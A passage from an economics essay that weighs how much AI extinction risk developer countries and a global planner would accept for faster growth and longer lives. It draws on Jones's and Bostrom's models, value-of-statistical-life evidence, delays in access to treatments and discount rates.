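Here c is consumption as a multiple of the American average. At half the American average, v is 2.5, and at a fifth it is 0.4. For small gains, the break-even diffusion share is v elsewhere divided by v in the developer country. This is 2.5/6 = 0.42 at half the American average and 0.4/6 = 0.07 at a fifth. With γ = 1, the shares were 0.88 and 0.73. If AI raises the developer country's consumption fourfold, the shares for γ = 2 fall to 0.27 and 0.04.

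The break-even share of 0.07 depends on a description of poor people's preferences that is very hard to believe. According to the formula, someone who consumes $8,000 a year would accept an 18.5% chance of death in return for a lasting 10% rise in consumption, or $800 a year. The average American in the same model would accept only a 1.5% chance. If the 0.07 were credible, it would almost settle the matter in favour of more risk, because both the historical evidence and the figures on AI use suggest that the diffusion share is several times higher.

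At lower incomes the results stop making sense. When c is below one seventh, or about $5,700 a year, v(c) is negative, meaning the person would be better off dead. Jones mentions an argument by the economist Sherwin Rosen that v(c) may even have to be at least 1, because a person would surely give up a year's consumption to be alive to consume it. With γ = 2, that condition fails for anyone who consumes less than two sevenths of the American average.

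| Utility curvature | Consumption at which v(c) = 1 | Consumption at which v(c) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | $270 | $100 |
| γ = 2 | $11,400 | $5,700 |
| γ = 3 | $19,200 | $11,100 |

A large part of the world's population lives below the limits for γ = 2 and γ = 3. According to figures in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011), average consumption per person in 2007, adjusted for price differences, was less than a seventh of the American level in Thailand, China, India, Kenya and Ethiopia. China in particular has become much richer since then, but Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries.

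A global planner can't use a model like this. In it, someone who consumes $4,000 a year has a welfare of −3, compared with 6 for the average American, so the planner would count that person's death as a gain. If enough people were that poor, the planner would welcome extinction even if AI offered nothing in return.

Economic theory allows for lives that are worse than death. Hammitt and Robinson cite an analysis by Theodore Bergstrom in which life can be worse than death when consumption is low enough. But there is no evidence that the threshold is $5,700 a year, and people who live on much less than that go to great lengths to stay alive. The $5,700 figure comes from fitting a curve to one fact about Americans and extending it to people whose lives are very different.

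We can at least check what the curve implies about low incomes, because billions of people have them.

### Using what people pay for safety

We can estimate the break-even share for small gains without choosing a utility function. The share depends on the value of a year of life in two places. If people in both have about the same number of years left, we can instead compare the value of a statistical life in each place, as a multiple of income there.

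Economists describe how the value of a statistical life changes with income by an income elasticity, e. If e is 1.5, a 1% rise in income goes with a 1.5% rise in the value of a statistical life. Robinson, Hammitt and O’Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, give a formula for how the multiple of income changes between countries. It implies that:

Break-even diffusion share = (income elsewhere ÷ income in the developer country)^(e − 1)

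When e is 1, people at every income level would give up the same fraction of their income for the same increase in safety. Rich and poor people would accept the same risk for the same percentage growth, so poverty is no reason for the planner to accept more risk. When e is above 1, poorer people would give up a smaller fraction of their income for safety than richer people would, and the break-even share falls.

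| Income elasticity, e | Share at half the developer's income | Share at a fifth | Share at a twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.82 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

An elasticity of 1.2 gives almost the same result as logarithmic utility, 0.72 compared with 0.73 at a fifth of the developer's income. The results are close because logarithmic utility (γ = 1) implies an elasticity of about 1.2 for the average American. In Jones's family of utility functions, the elasticity at consumption c is γ + 1/v(c). With γ = 2, it is about 2.2 for the average American and rises to 4.5 at a fifth of American consumption, which is why the model's results there are so extreme. Evidence about the elasticity also helps show whether a single curve with γ = 2 can describe both rich and poor countries.

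### What the evidence says about the elasticity

Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life mainly by comparing the wages of workers whose jobs carry different risks of death, or by asking people in surveys what they would pay for a small reduction in risk. Both methods are hard to use well, and researchers have used them far more often in rich countries than in poor ones.

In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) combined 953 estimates of the value of a statistical life from 68 wage studies. They found that the income elasticity of this value was 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and about 1.1 in other countries, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1. The elasticity was 2.58 among the lowest estimates of the value of life and 0.35 among the highest. This fits the idea that the elasticity is higher where people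 are poorer, though Viscusi and Masterman say other factors correlated with income could explain the pattern.

Of the 13 foreign countries in Viscusi and Masterman's sample, only India and Pakistan did not have high incomes. The foreign estimates averaged $15.6 million per statistical life, compared with $13.0 million for the American ones, even though foreign incomes were about 30% lower. Viscusi and Masterman think this happened because researchers abroad treated American results as a guide to what was plausible. This could hide a real difference between rich and poor countries. Their statistical correction for selective publication hardly changed the foreign elasticity, but the sample has too few poor countries to show clearly how well the correction worked.

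In a later study of surveys, *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2018), the same two economists, Masterman and Viscusi, report an income elasticity of about 0.55 for richer countries and 1.0 for poorer ones.

Robinson and colleagues got a higher figure by looking only at studies from countries that had low or middle incomes at some point in the previous 20 years. They found 26 usable studies from 15 countries, none of which was still low-income. Comparing these studies with an American estimate implied elasticities between 1.1 and 2.6, with a mean of 1.5. They recommend 1.5 as the usual choice for poorer countries.

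That mean depends partly on which results they excluded. They dropped 12 of the 27 estimates as implausible, including every one in which the value of life was a higher multiple of income than in the United States. Any such estimate implies an elasticity below 1, so all the remaining ones had to be above 1. They did this because it would be odd for people with urgent needs to spend a larger share of their income on small reductions in risk. They also dropped very low estimates, which would often have implied a high elasticity. But the argument about AI depends on whether poorer people value safety less relative to income, and this procedure partly assumes that they do.

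The largest recent review is *Potential VSL adjustment factors* (VSL is the value of a statistical life), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It draws on 276 studies from 49 countries and puts the elasticity at around 1.0 to 1.1 overall. In separate analyses of low- and middle-income countries, the elasticity ranges from 1.16 to 2.14. The companion chapter, *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, advises governments to use 1 and, when they study poorer countries, to check whether their conclusions would change at 1.5.

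Studies that follow one country as it gets richer have produced some of the highest elasticities, but these are sensitive to assumptions. Hammitt and Robinson describe a study of Taiwanese wages between 1982 and 1997 that put the elasticity between 2 and 3. According to the OECD's review, a newer analysis of wages from the same period gives 2 to 5 if rising incomes explain the whole change, but only 0.65 to 0.91 after accounting for how workers choose their jobs. Surveys in China in 2005 and 2016 imply an elasticity of 3 if people's attitudes to safety did not change in between. Two identical surveys in the Czech Republic, five years apart, imply 0.77.

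Theory also limits how high the elasticity can be. Hammitt and Robinson argue, for much the same reason as Rosen, that the value of a statistical life should be at least as large as a person's future consumption. Starting from an American value of $6.3 million, an elasticity of 2 gives a value of $22,500 for India, which is less than future consumption of about $36,000. The elasticity between the two countries would have to be below about 1.8 to avoid this. Robinson and colleagues instead set a minimum value of 20 times annual income. Since the American value is about 160 times income, this rule would keep the break-even diffusion share from falling below one eighth, however poor a country was.

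### How the elasticity changes the answer

The evidence is consistent with an elasticity of about 1 to 1.5 between the United States and poorer countries. This range is wide enough to reverse the answer. In the example where people elsewhere have a fifth of the developer's income, the break-even share is 1 if the elasticity is 1 and 0.45 if it is 1.5.

Judging by earlier technologies, the diffusion share is a little under 0.6; judging by current use of AI in the Global South, it is about 0.49. Neither is a good measure of what advanced AI would do. The developer country would accept as much risk as the planner at an elasticity of about 1.34 with the first share and about 1.44 with the second. With either share, it accepts more risk than the planner would at the OECD's recommended elasticity of 1, and less at the 1.5 that Robinson and colleagues prefer.

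Most of the evidence favours the lower end of this range, which supports the view that developer countries accept too much risk. But that evidence comes mainly from rich countries, and studies of poorer ones tend to give higher figures. The estimates closest to 1 are therefore the least informative about people in poorer countries, whose preferences matter most here.

Curvature also matters when the gains are large, because the formula based on e is exact only for small gains or logarithmic utility. Suppose γ is 2 everywhere, we set the value of life in each country from the evidence instead of from Jones's American curve, and AI would raise the developer's consumption fourfold. The break-even share at a fifth of the developer's income then falls from 0.72 to 0.57 if e is 1.2, and from 0.45 to 0.29 if e is 1.5. It falls because rich people eventually gain little from becoming richer, so the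 rest of the world needs a smaller percentage gain to match them. If e is 1.2, even the rough historical figure would then be about enough. If e is 1, the share remains 1 whatever the size of the gain.

The break-even share also depends on how income is measured. Robinson and colleagues report that India's average income in 2015 was $6,060 after adjusting for local prices but only $1,600 at exchange rates. The American figure was about $57,000 on either measure. With an elasticity of 1.5, India's break-even share would be about 0.32 using price-adjusted income and 0.17 using exchange rates. Price-adjusted income is the better guide to how people live, but many published elasticities, including those of Viscusi and Masterman, use exchange rates. Combining an elasticity estimated on one measure with incomes on the other gives the wrong share.

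### Growth that would happen anyway

Poorer countries can also grow by adopting existing technology, so they need less from AI. The forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* shows how other sources of growth affect the results of Jones's model of how long to run the AI. When consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, the planner runs the AI for less time or never starts it. In the most affected case, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15.

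The post treats everyone alike, but many poorer countries grow faster than the United States. The next table uses Jones's fuller model, in which AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of extinction. It keeps his assumptions about mortality and discounting, and uses logarithmic utility.

| Country | Growth without AI | Growth with AI | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2% | 10% | 36% |
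| A fifth as rich | 2% | 10% | 43% |
| A fifth as rich | 5% | 10% | 27% |
| A fifth as rich | 5% | 13% | 37% |

If both countries would otherwise grow at the same rate, the poorer one accepts more risk, as the argument implies. But if the poorer country would grow at 5% without AI, and AI would raise that only to the same 10% as everywhere else, it should accept less risk than the United States. If AI adds eight percentage points to growth in both places, the most risk each should accept is almost the same.

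The 5% rows exaggerate the effect because they assume the country grows at that rate forever, whereas growth usually slows as a country catches up. They apply better to India than to countries where incomes have hardly risen for decades. For people in a stagnant economy, AI might be the best chance of a much higher income, provided whatever has held their country back doesn't also keep AI out.

### Whether low willingness to pay reflects only a lack of money

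A woman in rural Uganda who can't afford to visit a clinic may still value her life highly. It can therefore seem wrong to use low spending on safety in poor countries as a reason to accept more risk there.

Robinson and colleagues agree that the value of a statistical life does not measure what a life is worth to the person or to society. The figure must be lower for the poor, because they have other urgent uses for the money they could spend on reducing risk. Hammitt and Robinson illustrate this with the average person in sub-Saharan Africa, whose income was about $1,900 in 2007. If that person had the same value of a statistical life as an American, they would be willing to spend $630, a third of their income, to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death.

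The break-even share compares each person's safety with that same person's income, so it avoids the most objectionable comparison, which is between a Ugandan's life and an American's. If the woman in Uganda spends little on safety because she needs the money for food, then extra income that buys food is worth a great deal to her. The argument for accepting more risk relies on her poverty both lowering what she can pay to avoid a risk and raising the value of growth to her.

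Using a single value of a statistical life for everyone would avoid putting a lower price on poor people's lives. The OECD recommends different values in most cases, but considers a single value reasonable for some policies that several countries share, such as those of the European Union. For AI, a planner who valued every life at the same number of dollars, and every dollar equally, would have a break-even share of 5 for people with a fifth of the developer's income. The planner would accept the developer's level of risk for them only if AI raised their incomes by five times the percentage it raised the developer's. This would treat lives equally but ignore how much more a dollar matters to a poor person, so the planner would turn down growth that poor people themselves might consider worth the danger.

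A better version of the objection is that the studies measure the wrong thing. Most measure what people would pay to be safer, which can't be more than they have. A developer country that builds dangerous AI imposes a risk on people who were safer before, so it may be more appropriate to measure how much compensation they would demand. Robinson and colleagues left studies of this kind out of their review, partly because the two measures often differ widely for reasons nobody understands well. If people everywhere would demand twice as much as they would pay, every country's threshold would fall by about half for small gains, but the break-even share would stay the same. It would rise only if the difference were larger in poor countries. That is plausible, because a lack of cash limits what poor people can pay but not what they can demand.

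Workers may also accept little extra pay for a dangerous job because they don't know about the danger or have no other offers. Of the 18 surveys that Robinson and colleagues reviewed, only 10 checked whether people would pay different amounts for bigger and smaller reductions in risk, and people passed the check in only six. Errors like these could make the value of life in poor countries look too low or too high, so better studies might move the break-even share in either direction.

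Finally, the studies that Robinson and colleagues reviewed measure only what adults would pay to reduce their own risk of death, but an AI catastrophe would also kill their children. The OECD's review notes that parents often value their children's safety more highly than their own, in some studies at least twice as highly. Poorer countries have younger populations, so people there would probably be more cautious than the figures for adults suggest. Children would also have more years to enjoy the growth, which would offset part of this effect.

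## Longer lives as a reason to accept more risk

How much risk people should accept for extra income depends on how fast the benefit of income shrinks and on how much poor people value safety. The evidence on both is weak, but neither matters much if the main benefit of AI is longer life. Suppose a person has 40 years left and gets a welfare of u from each one. If AI would extend this to 50 years of the same quality, the person's risk threshold is:

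1 − 40u/50u = 20%

The value of a year of life, u, cancels out, so a banker in Boston and a farmer in Bihar who each have 40 years left would both accept up to a 20% risk of death for ten more years, even though the banker consumes far more each year. This holds as long as both lives are worth living and a later year counts as much as an earlier one.

Health gains also avoid the limit that a γ above 1 puts on the value of growth. An extra year of life adds a year's welfare, and that year is worth more if people have become richer by then. Jones says gains in life expectancy are "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change a person's chance of dying. Suppose 1% of people die each year, and AI halves that rate but adds a 0.3% yearly chance of extinction. Each person's total risk of dying then falls from 1% a year to 0.8%.

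### Halving the death rate

Jones adds longer lives to his fuller model, in which AI raises growth from 2% a year to 10% but carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. If AI succeeds, the death rate falls to 0.5% and life expectancy doubles to 200 years. This raises the threshold from 4.9% to 29.0% with γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with γ = 3.

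The next table separates the two benefits. Jones gives the first and last columns of results. The middle column applies his formula to an AI that lengthens lives but leaves growth at 2%.

| Utility curvature | Faster growth only | Longer lives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 | 35% | 28% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% |

Curvature greatly changes the value of growth but barely affects the value of longer life. Most of the middle column comes from a ratio of discount rates. Jones discounts future welfare at 1% a year after allowing for births, and the death rate adds to this discount because people receive no welfare after they die. The total discount rate is 2% a year without AI and 1.5% with it, so a steady stream of welfare would justify a risk of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%.

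Jones's model holds births per person constant, so a lower death rate also makes the population grow faster. To check that his result doesn't depend on this faster growth, he considers a world where the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. In that world, doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%.

An economist who favours a high γ therefore has good reason to be cautious about an AI that only makes people richer, but much less reason if it would also cure diseases. With γ = 2, even a smaller fall in the death rate than Jones assumes, from 1% to 0.9%, would justify a risk of about 5%, roughly the same as raising growth from 2% to 10% would.

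### Launching now or never

Bostrom gets his much higher threshold of 97% by assuming a far larger gain and, in his simplest model, no discounting. He compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He estimates that the average person would live another 40 years without it, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. Someone who faced that risk indefinitely would live another 1,400 years on average.

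The threshold is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. Bostrom also considers a smaller success that raises remaining life to only 60 years, perhaps because ageing turns out to be hard to treat. The threshold is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life after success were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to 67%.

On these assumptions, Bostrom thinks comparing superintelligence to Russian roulette is misleading. He prefers to compare it to a risky operation for a patient with a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people alive now will die within several decades if nothing changes.

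The 97% figure assumes that 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40. Many people would disagree, and Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. His later models allow for this by valuing each additional year less than the last, with a curvature of 0.26, which he describes as typical of health economics. Using that curvature in the simple choice would lower the thresholds from 97% to 93% and from 33% to 26%. It also implies that people would accept a 40% risk of death to double their remaining life, which still seems high. For someone who would accept only a 10% risk, the same kind of curve gives a threshold of 42% for the 1,400 years. The very high thresholds therefore depend on people being fairly willing to risk their lives, although even a cautious person might accept a large risk for a gain that big.

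### Killing most people so that the rest live longer

In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk in his formula could also represent the share of humanity expected to die at launch. A reader objects to this in *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom) of…*, an online exchange with Bostrom. (P(doom) is an informal term for the probability that AI causes human extinction.) The reader argues that if a 97% chance that everyone dies is worth taking, then by the same calculation, it is also worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The reader expects almost everyone to find that deal horrifying.

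The reader adds that the gamble Bostrom considers, a 97% risk of extinction, is worse than the certain killing of 97% of humanity. If 3% survive, they can have children and continue whatever people value about human life, whereas extinction ends all of it. So anyone who cares even slightly about future generations and rejects the certain killing should also reject the gamble.

Bostrom replied that his simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out how the benefits are distributed and the possibility that extra years become less valuable, which is why he goes on to more complicated models. He also suggested that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. Choosing the victims by lottery would give everyone an equal chance but very unequal outcomes.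 The reader answered that launching is still best under the later models at some level of risk, often a high one, and that the same comparison can be made at that level.

The problem remains with smaller numbers. In the 60-year case, killing a third of humanity to give everyone else 20 more years would be acceptable under the formula. But people do accept some trades of this kind, such as speed limits that allow faster travel at the risk of more deaths. The objection is a strong reason not to treat expected years of life as the only thing that matters, but a much weaker reason to think that longer life can never justify risk. It also doesn't establish the right threshold, and it applies equally to Jones's model.

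In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. He finds this strange from a philosopher whose earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. He also complains that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He thinks the average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would find the question absurd rather than name even 1%. Imposing the gamble on such people for their own good would be paternalism, and Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss their consent.

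Häggström offers no survey for his guess about the average person, but his point about preferences is a good one. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, and suggests that an old person's wish to protect a grandchild may roughly cancel out a young person's wish to save a grandparent. A wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out like this. Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as 40 more years of their own life. In the 60-year case, their threshold falls from 33% to 1 − 80/100, or 20%. In the 1,400-year case, it falls only to 94%.

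Bostrom has told critics that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view the whole truth, and that it is worth working out what one moral view implies before combining it with others. His paper also warns that the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy. Häggström had anticipated this defence and isn't satisfied by it; he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, when policymakers might act on it.

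### When other countries get the treatments

A catastrophe would kill everyone at the same time, but a treatment may reach some countries decades after others. Suppose people outside the developer country must wait D years for it. Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so the chance of surviving the wait is e^(−D/40). Expected remaining life is then:

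40 × (1 − e^(−D/40)) + e^(−D/40) × (life after success)

The first term is the expected years lived during the wait, and the second is the longer life that follows for those who survive it. The table gives the resulting thresholds.

| Delay | Threshold if success gives 60 years | Threshold if success gives 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 97% |
| 10 years | 28% | 96% |
| 20 years | 23% | 95% |
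| 40 years | 15.5% | 93% |
| Never arrives | 0% | 0% |

Delay matters a lot when the gain is modest, but even a 40-year delay barely lowers the threshold when the gain is enormous, because about a third of people would survive the wait and then live for many centuries.

Countries have often waited a long time for new medical technology. *Implementing new health interventions in developing countries* (Brooks, Smith and colleagues, 2012) measured how long countries took to begin using four vaccines and three malaria interventions after their first approval or its equivalent. Five years after approval, no low-income country was using any of the vaccines. After ten years, an average of only 4% were using each one. For the malaria interventions, the average was 7% after five years and 37% after ten.

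Fifteen years after the hepatitis B vaccine was approved in 1982, only 10% of low-income countries were using it. By 2011, 93% of all countries had introduced it. Meanwhile, international donors had begun to pay for vaccines in poor countries. Brooks and colleagues found that countries tended to start using a product after it had funding and a recommendation from the World Health Organization. Only the recommendation was linked to faster adoption in all their statistical tests. Their figures understate how long patients wait, because a national programme can take years to reach most of the people who need it.

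HIV drugs followed a similar pattern. Effective combinations were widely used in rich countries by the late 1990s, but most Africans who needed them still weren't getting them in 2005.

For ordinary medicines, the delays can be much shorter. *Impacts of intellectual property provisions in trade treaties on access to medicine*, a systematic review, cites Berndt and Cockburn's estimate of the median delay after first launch for new medicines between 2000 and 2009, which was 4.5 to 5 years in India, about a year in Germany and less than two months in the United States. *Changes in launch delay and availability of pharmaceuticals in 30 European markets* (Büssgen and Stargardt, 2022) found that the average delay in Europe fell from 37 months in 2000 to 12 months in 2017. The real fall may be smaller, because long delays for medicines first launched in 2017 may not yet have appeared in the data.

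A five-year delay like India's would lower the threshold in the 60-year case only from 33% to 31%. But launch dates don't show how many people can afford a medicine, and some medicines never arrive. *Extent and causes of the collapse in the registration of innovative medications*, a study of Lebanon, distinguishes the time a country waits for new medicines from the number it never gets. In Bostrom's model, if half the people outside the developer country never receive a treatment, average life expectancy there falls as much as if they all waited 28 years.

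In *Can medical product development be better aligned with global needs?*, Moorthy and Yamey (2022) say that the delay for poorer countries can reach several decades, and that companies develop few products for many of the diseases that need them most. Treatments for ageing might be an exception, because people in rich and poor countries all age and the same therapy could work for everyone.

People in poorer countries may also gain proportionally more from the same treatment, because they have slightly fewer years left on average, even though they tend to be younger. Suppose they have 36 years left, compared with 40 in the developer country, and success would give everyone 60. Their threshold would be 40% with no delay, compared with 33% in the developer country. A delay of about ten years would remove the difference.

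To see how health changes the gap, we can add it to the two-group example, where 4% of the world's people live in the developer country. Suppose that success still raises consumption there fourfold and also lengthens remaining life from 40 years to 60. The developer's threshold rises from 18.8% to 45.8%. The planner's threshold depends on how far the income gains spread and how soon people elsewhere get the treatments. (The table assumes that the income gains arrive at once and that nobody discounts the future.)

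| Delay in treatments elsewhere | Planner's threshold, diffusion share 0.5 | Planner's threshold, diffusion share 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| 5 years | 40.4% | 47.2% |
| 10 years | 38.3% | 45.3% |
| 20 years | 34.5% | 41.9% |
| Never arrive | 16.3% | 25.6% |

Longer lives raise the planner's threshold in every row, which supports accepting more risk than income gains alone would justify. They also raise the developer's threshold. At a diffusion share of 0.5, the gap between the two thresholds shrinks from about 5 percentage points to 3 if everyone gets the life-extending treatments at once, but grows to 11 if the treatments arrive elsewhere 20 years later. At a diffusion share of 1, the developer is too cautious if treatments arrive elsewhere within about nine years and accepts too much risk if they take longer.

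An enormous gain in lifespan makes the planner surprisingly tolerant of unequal access. Suppose only people in the developer country get the treatments, they live another 1,400 years, and we count only years of life. A planner who adds up everyone's years would then accept a 58% chance of killing everyone in the world to extend the lives of 4% of them. This is close to the deal that Bostrom's critic found horrifying, except that the beneficiaries all live in one country.

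### How fast science has lengthened lives

The figures so far are based on an assumed gain in lifespan from AI. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, works from the historical record instead. Global life expectancy rose by about four months a year for several decades before 2019. Clancy attributes 56% of that increase to science, so a year of scientific progress adds about 0.26% to a person's lifetime welfare through better health. Higher income adds another 0.125%.

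Health therefore accounts for about two thirds of the benefit. Clancy assumes that a year of healthy life is worth two units of log income, whereas Jones's figure for the United States is six. With Jones's figure, the benefit from income would shrink to about 0.04%, and health would account for 86% of the total.

Clancy weighs these benefits against the danger that advances in biology will let small groups engineer deadly viruses. He imagines a parent who could pause science for a year, and so delay the start of this danger until a year after their child's birth. If the danger kills a fraction d of people each year, the pause saves the child from a risk of d. It also protects the grandchild, who would never be born if the child died, so the pause is worth 2d of a lifetime's welfare. But the grandchild loses the 0.386% that a year of science would have added. The pause breaks even when d is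 about 0.2% a year, or 0.12% in Clancy's preferred, more detailed model.

Forecasts of the actual danger are lower. Clancy uses a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) debated long-term risks. He thinks their forecasts imply 0.002% to 0.04% extra deaths a year, which would make the benefits of science at least three times as large as the harm.

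The answer is much less clear once Clancy includes extinction. The experts' forecasts of extinction risk were about 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, using the experts' forecasts, speeding up science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of the world's current welfare. Clancy deliberately leaves out the danger from AI itself, so his result doesn't show whether AI is worth the risk. It does suggest that the health benefits of science can easily outweigh a small increase in ordinary deaths, but may not outweigh even a remote chance of extinction.

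The assumptions about AI are ambitious by historical standards. At the past rate, adding 20 years to life expectancy would take about 60 years. Much of the past increase came from saving infants and children, which does little for the remaining lifespan of adults. To match Bostrom's 60-year case, AI would have to produce, within a few years of launch, a gain that has taken medicine generations.

By late 2026, there was no good evidence that AI had lowered death rates. In 2023, Jones had pointed to AI systems that predict protein shapes, help discover drugs and interpret medical images. These systems can speed up parts of medical research, but a promising molecule still has to go through human trials. Bostrom expects that even systems close to human-level general intelligence would not reduce mortality quickly, because trials are slow and treatments then take more time to reach most of the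 world.

Some of the health gains may not require AI that could kill everyone. Bostrom accepts that specialised systems, or medical research without advanced AI, might produce effective treatments for ageing. People would then have less to gain from superintelligence. If such treatments had already raised average remaining life from 40 years to 50, a superintelligence that raised it to 60 would justify a risk of up to 17% instead of 33%.

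## Discount rates and future generations

Most of the 1,400 years in Bostrom's example are centuries away, and the thresholds above 90% depend on counting each of them as much as next year. Economists use a discount rate to describe how people often care less about a benefit the longer they have to wait for it. At 3% a year, a year of life a decade from now counts for about three quarters as much as one today, and all the years more than 120 years away together count for less than the coming year.

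A discount rate can describe how much the later years of one person's life count, or how much people who haven't been born yet count. Someone could give less weight to their own old age and still think a child born in 2150 matters as much as one born today. Economists often call discounting a "preference", which makes sense for a person who wants something sooner. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* points out that the word is misleading for a society, because it is far less obvious that a society can have preferences.

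A nation and the global planner might also use different discount rates, or disagree about whether unborn people count at all. The like-for-like comparison assumes that they agree on both, but people who argue about AI risk often don't make that assumption.

### Discounting within one life

Bostrom treats 3% a year as a medium rate. It covers only impatience, since his model already allows for the chance of dying before a benefit arrives. If m is a person's yearly chance of death and r is the discount rate, their remaining life is worth:

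1/(m + r) years

Someone with 40 years left has an annual mortality rate, m, of 2.5%, so at a 3% discount rate their remaining life is worth 18.2 years. If they had 1,400 years left, it would be worth 32.6 years. The threshold is therefore 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%, compared with 97% when nobody discounts. Even a life that never ended would be worth only 33.3 years and would justify a risk of 45%.

At this rate, how soon people get the treatments matters a great deal. The table combines discounting with the delay formula for treatments that raise remaining life from 40 to 1,400 years.

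| Delay | Threshold, no discounting | Threshold, 1% a year | Threshold, 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 69% | 44% |
| 10 years | 96% | 61% | 31% |
| 20 years | 95% | 53% | 21% |
| 40 years | 93% | 36% | 8% |

During a 20-year wait, about 39% of people die. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the gain to the survivors counts for 55% as much as it would today. Together, the deaths and the discounting cut the value of the treatment by two thirds.

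Suppose 4% of the world's people live in the developer country and get the treatments at once, while everyone else waits 20 years. If we count only years of life and neither the country nor the planner discounts them, the country's threshold is 97% and the planner's is about 95%. If both discount at 3% a year, the country's threshold falls to 44% and the planner's to 22%, so the gap grows from less than 2 percentage points to 22.

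Discounting matters less when AI improves life immediately than when it lengthens life. An AI that doubled everyone's quality of life without adding any years would justify a risk of up to 50% at any discount rate, if the improvement came immediately. With a 20-year wait, the acceptable risk falls to 38% without discounting and 25% at 3% a year. Bostrom finds that if AI only lengthens life, more impatient people should want to launch it later, because most of the gain is far away. But impatience can be a reason to launch sooner if AI also makes life much better.

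### The long run when AI only makes people richer

Jones's model adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date and applies a single discount rate, so it doesn't separate one person's later years from the lives of people born later. To see what happens when the future counts for more, Jones lowers the discount rate, after allowing for births, from 1% a year to −0.45% in a scenario where AI delivers unlimited consumption on the first day.

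A planner who discounts at 0.5% a year in a world where births add 0.95% a year to the population would have a rate of −0.45%. The rate is negative because population growth from births exceeds the planner's discounting, not because anyone values the future above the present. Adding the 1% death rate gives an effective discount rate of 0.55%, down from 2%.

| Utility curvature | Wealth only, 1% | Wealth only, −0.45% | Death rate also halved, 1% | Death rate also halved, −0.45% |
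|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 | 93% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| γ = 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30% | 91% |
| γ = 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 27% | 91% |

When AI brings only wealth, giving the future more weight lowers the threshold. Jones's formula for this case is:

Threshold = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g/r)

Here v is the value of a year of life today, g is growth without AI and r is the effective discount rate. With γ = 2 and v = 6, the first fraction is one seventh, or 14.3%. This is the risk that unlimited consumption would justify if incomes otherwise stayed constant. The second fraction adjusts for ordinary growth. It is one half at an effective rate of 2%, which gives a threshold of 7.1%, and about 0.22 at a rate of 0.55%, which gives 3.1%. The threshold approaches zero as the effective rate does.

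With γ above 1, welfare has a ceiling, and ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring people close to it. The AI only gets them there sooner, so its advantage is temporary, whereas extinction also destroys the welfare of everyone who would have lived after ordinary growth had caught up. Giving those later people more weight therefore makes accepting the extinction risk look worse.

This argument assumes that AI doesn't raise the ceiling. Tom Houlden's forum post *‘The AI Dilemma’* reports a doubt from the economist Philip Trammell, who notes that unlimited wealth buys a better life today than it would have 1,000 years ago, because there are new medicines, foods and machines to buy. AI could raise the ceiling permanently if it led to products that people would otherwise never have. A lasting rise of 10% would justify a risk of about 9% even to a planner who didn't discount the future.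 If people would have invented the same products a century later without AI, the threshold would still fall to zero.

### Poorer countries that are growing quickly

A poor country that would grow quickly without AI has more to lose than its present income suggests, and a lower discount rate strengthens this effect. The next table applies the same formula to two countries with γ = 2, again under the assumption that AI would bring unlimited consumption to everyone.

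| Country | Growth without AI | Threshold, effective rate 2% | Threshold, effective rate 0.55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Half as rich | 2% | 14.3% | 6.2% |
| Half as rich | 5% | 8.2% | 2.8% |

At the higher discount rate, the fast-growing country should accept slightly more risk than the United States. At the lower rate, it should accept slightly less, even though its people are only half as rich today. As before, assuming 5% growth forever exaggerates the effect. Still, someone who gives great weight to the future can't also assume that poverty today is a strong reason to accept AI risk, at least in countries that are growing out of poverty.

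### Longer lives and larger populations

If AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate instead raises the threshold, from 30% to 91% with γ = 2.

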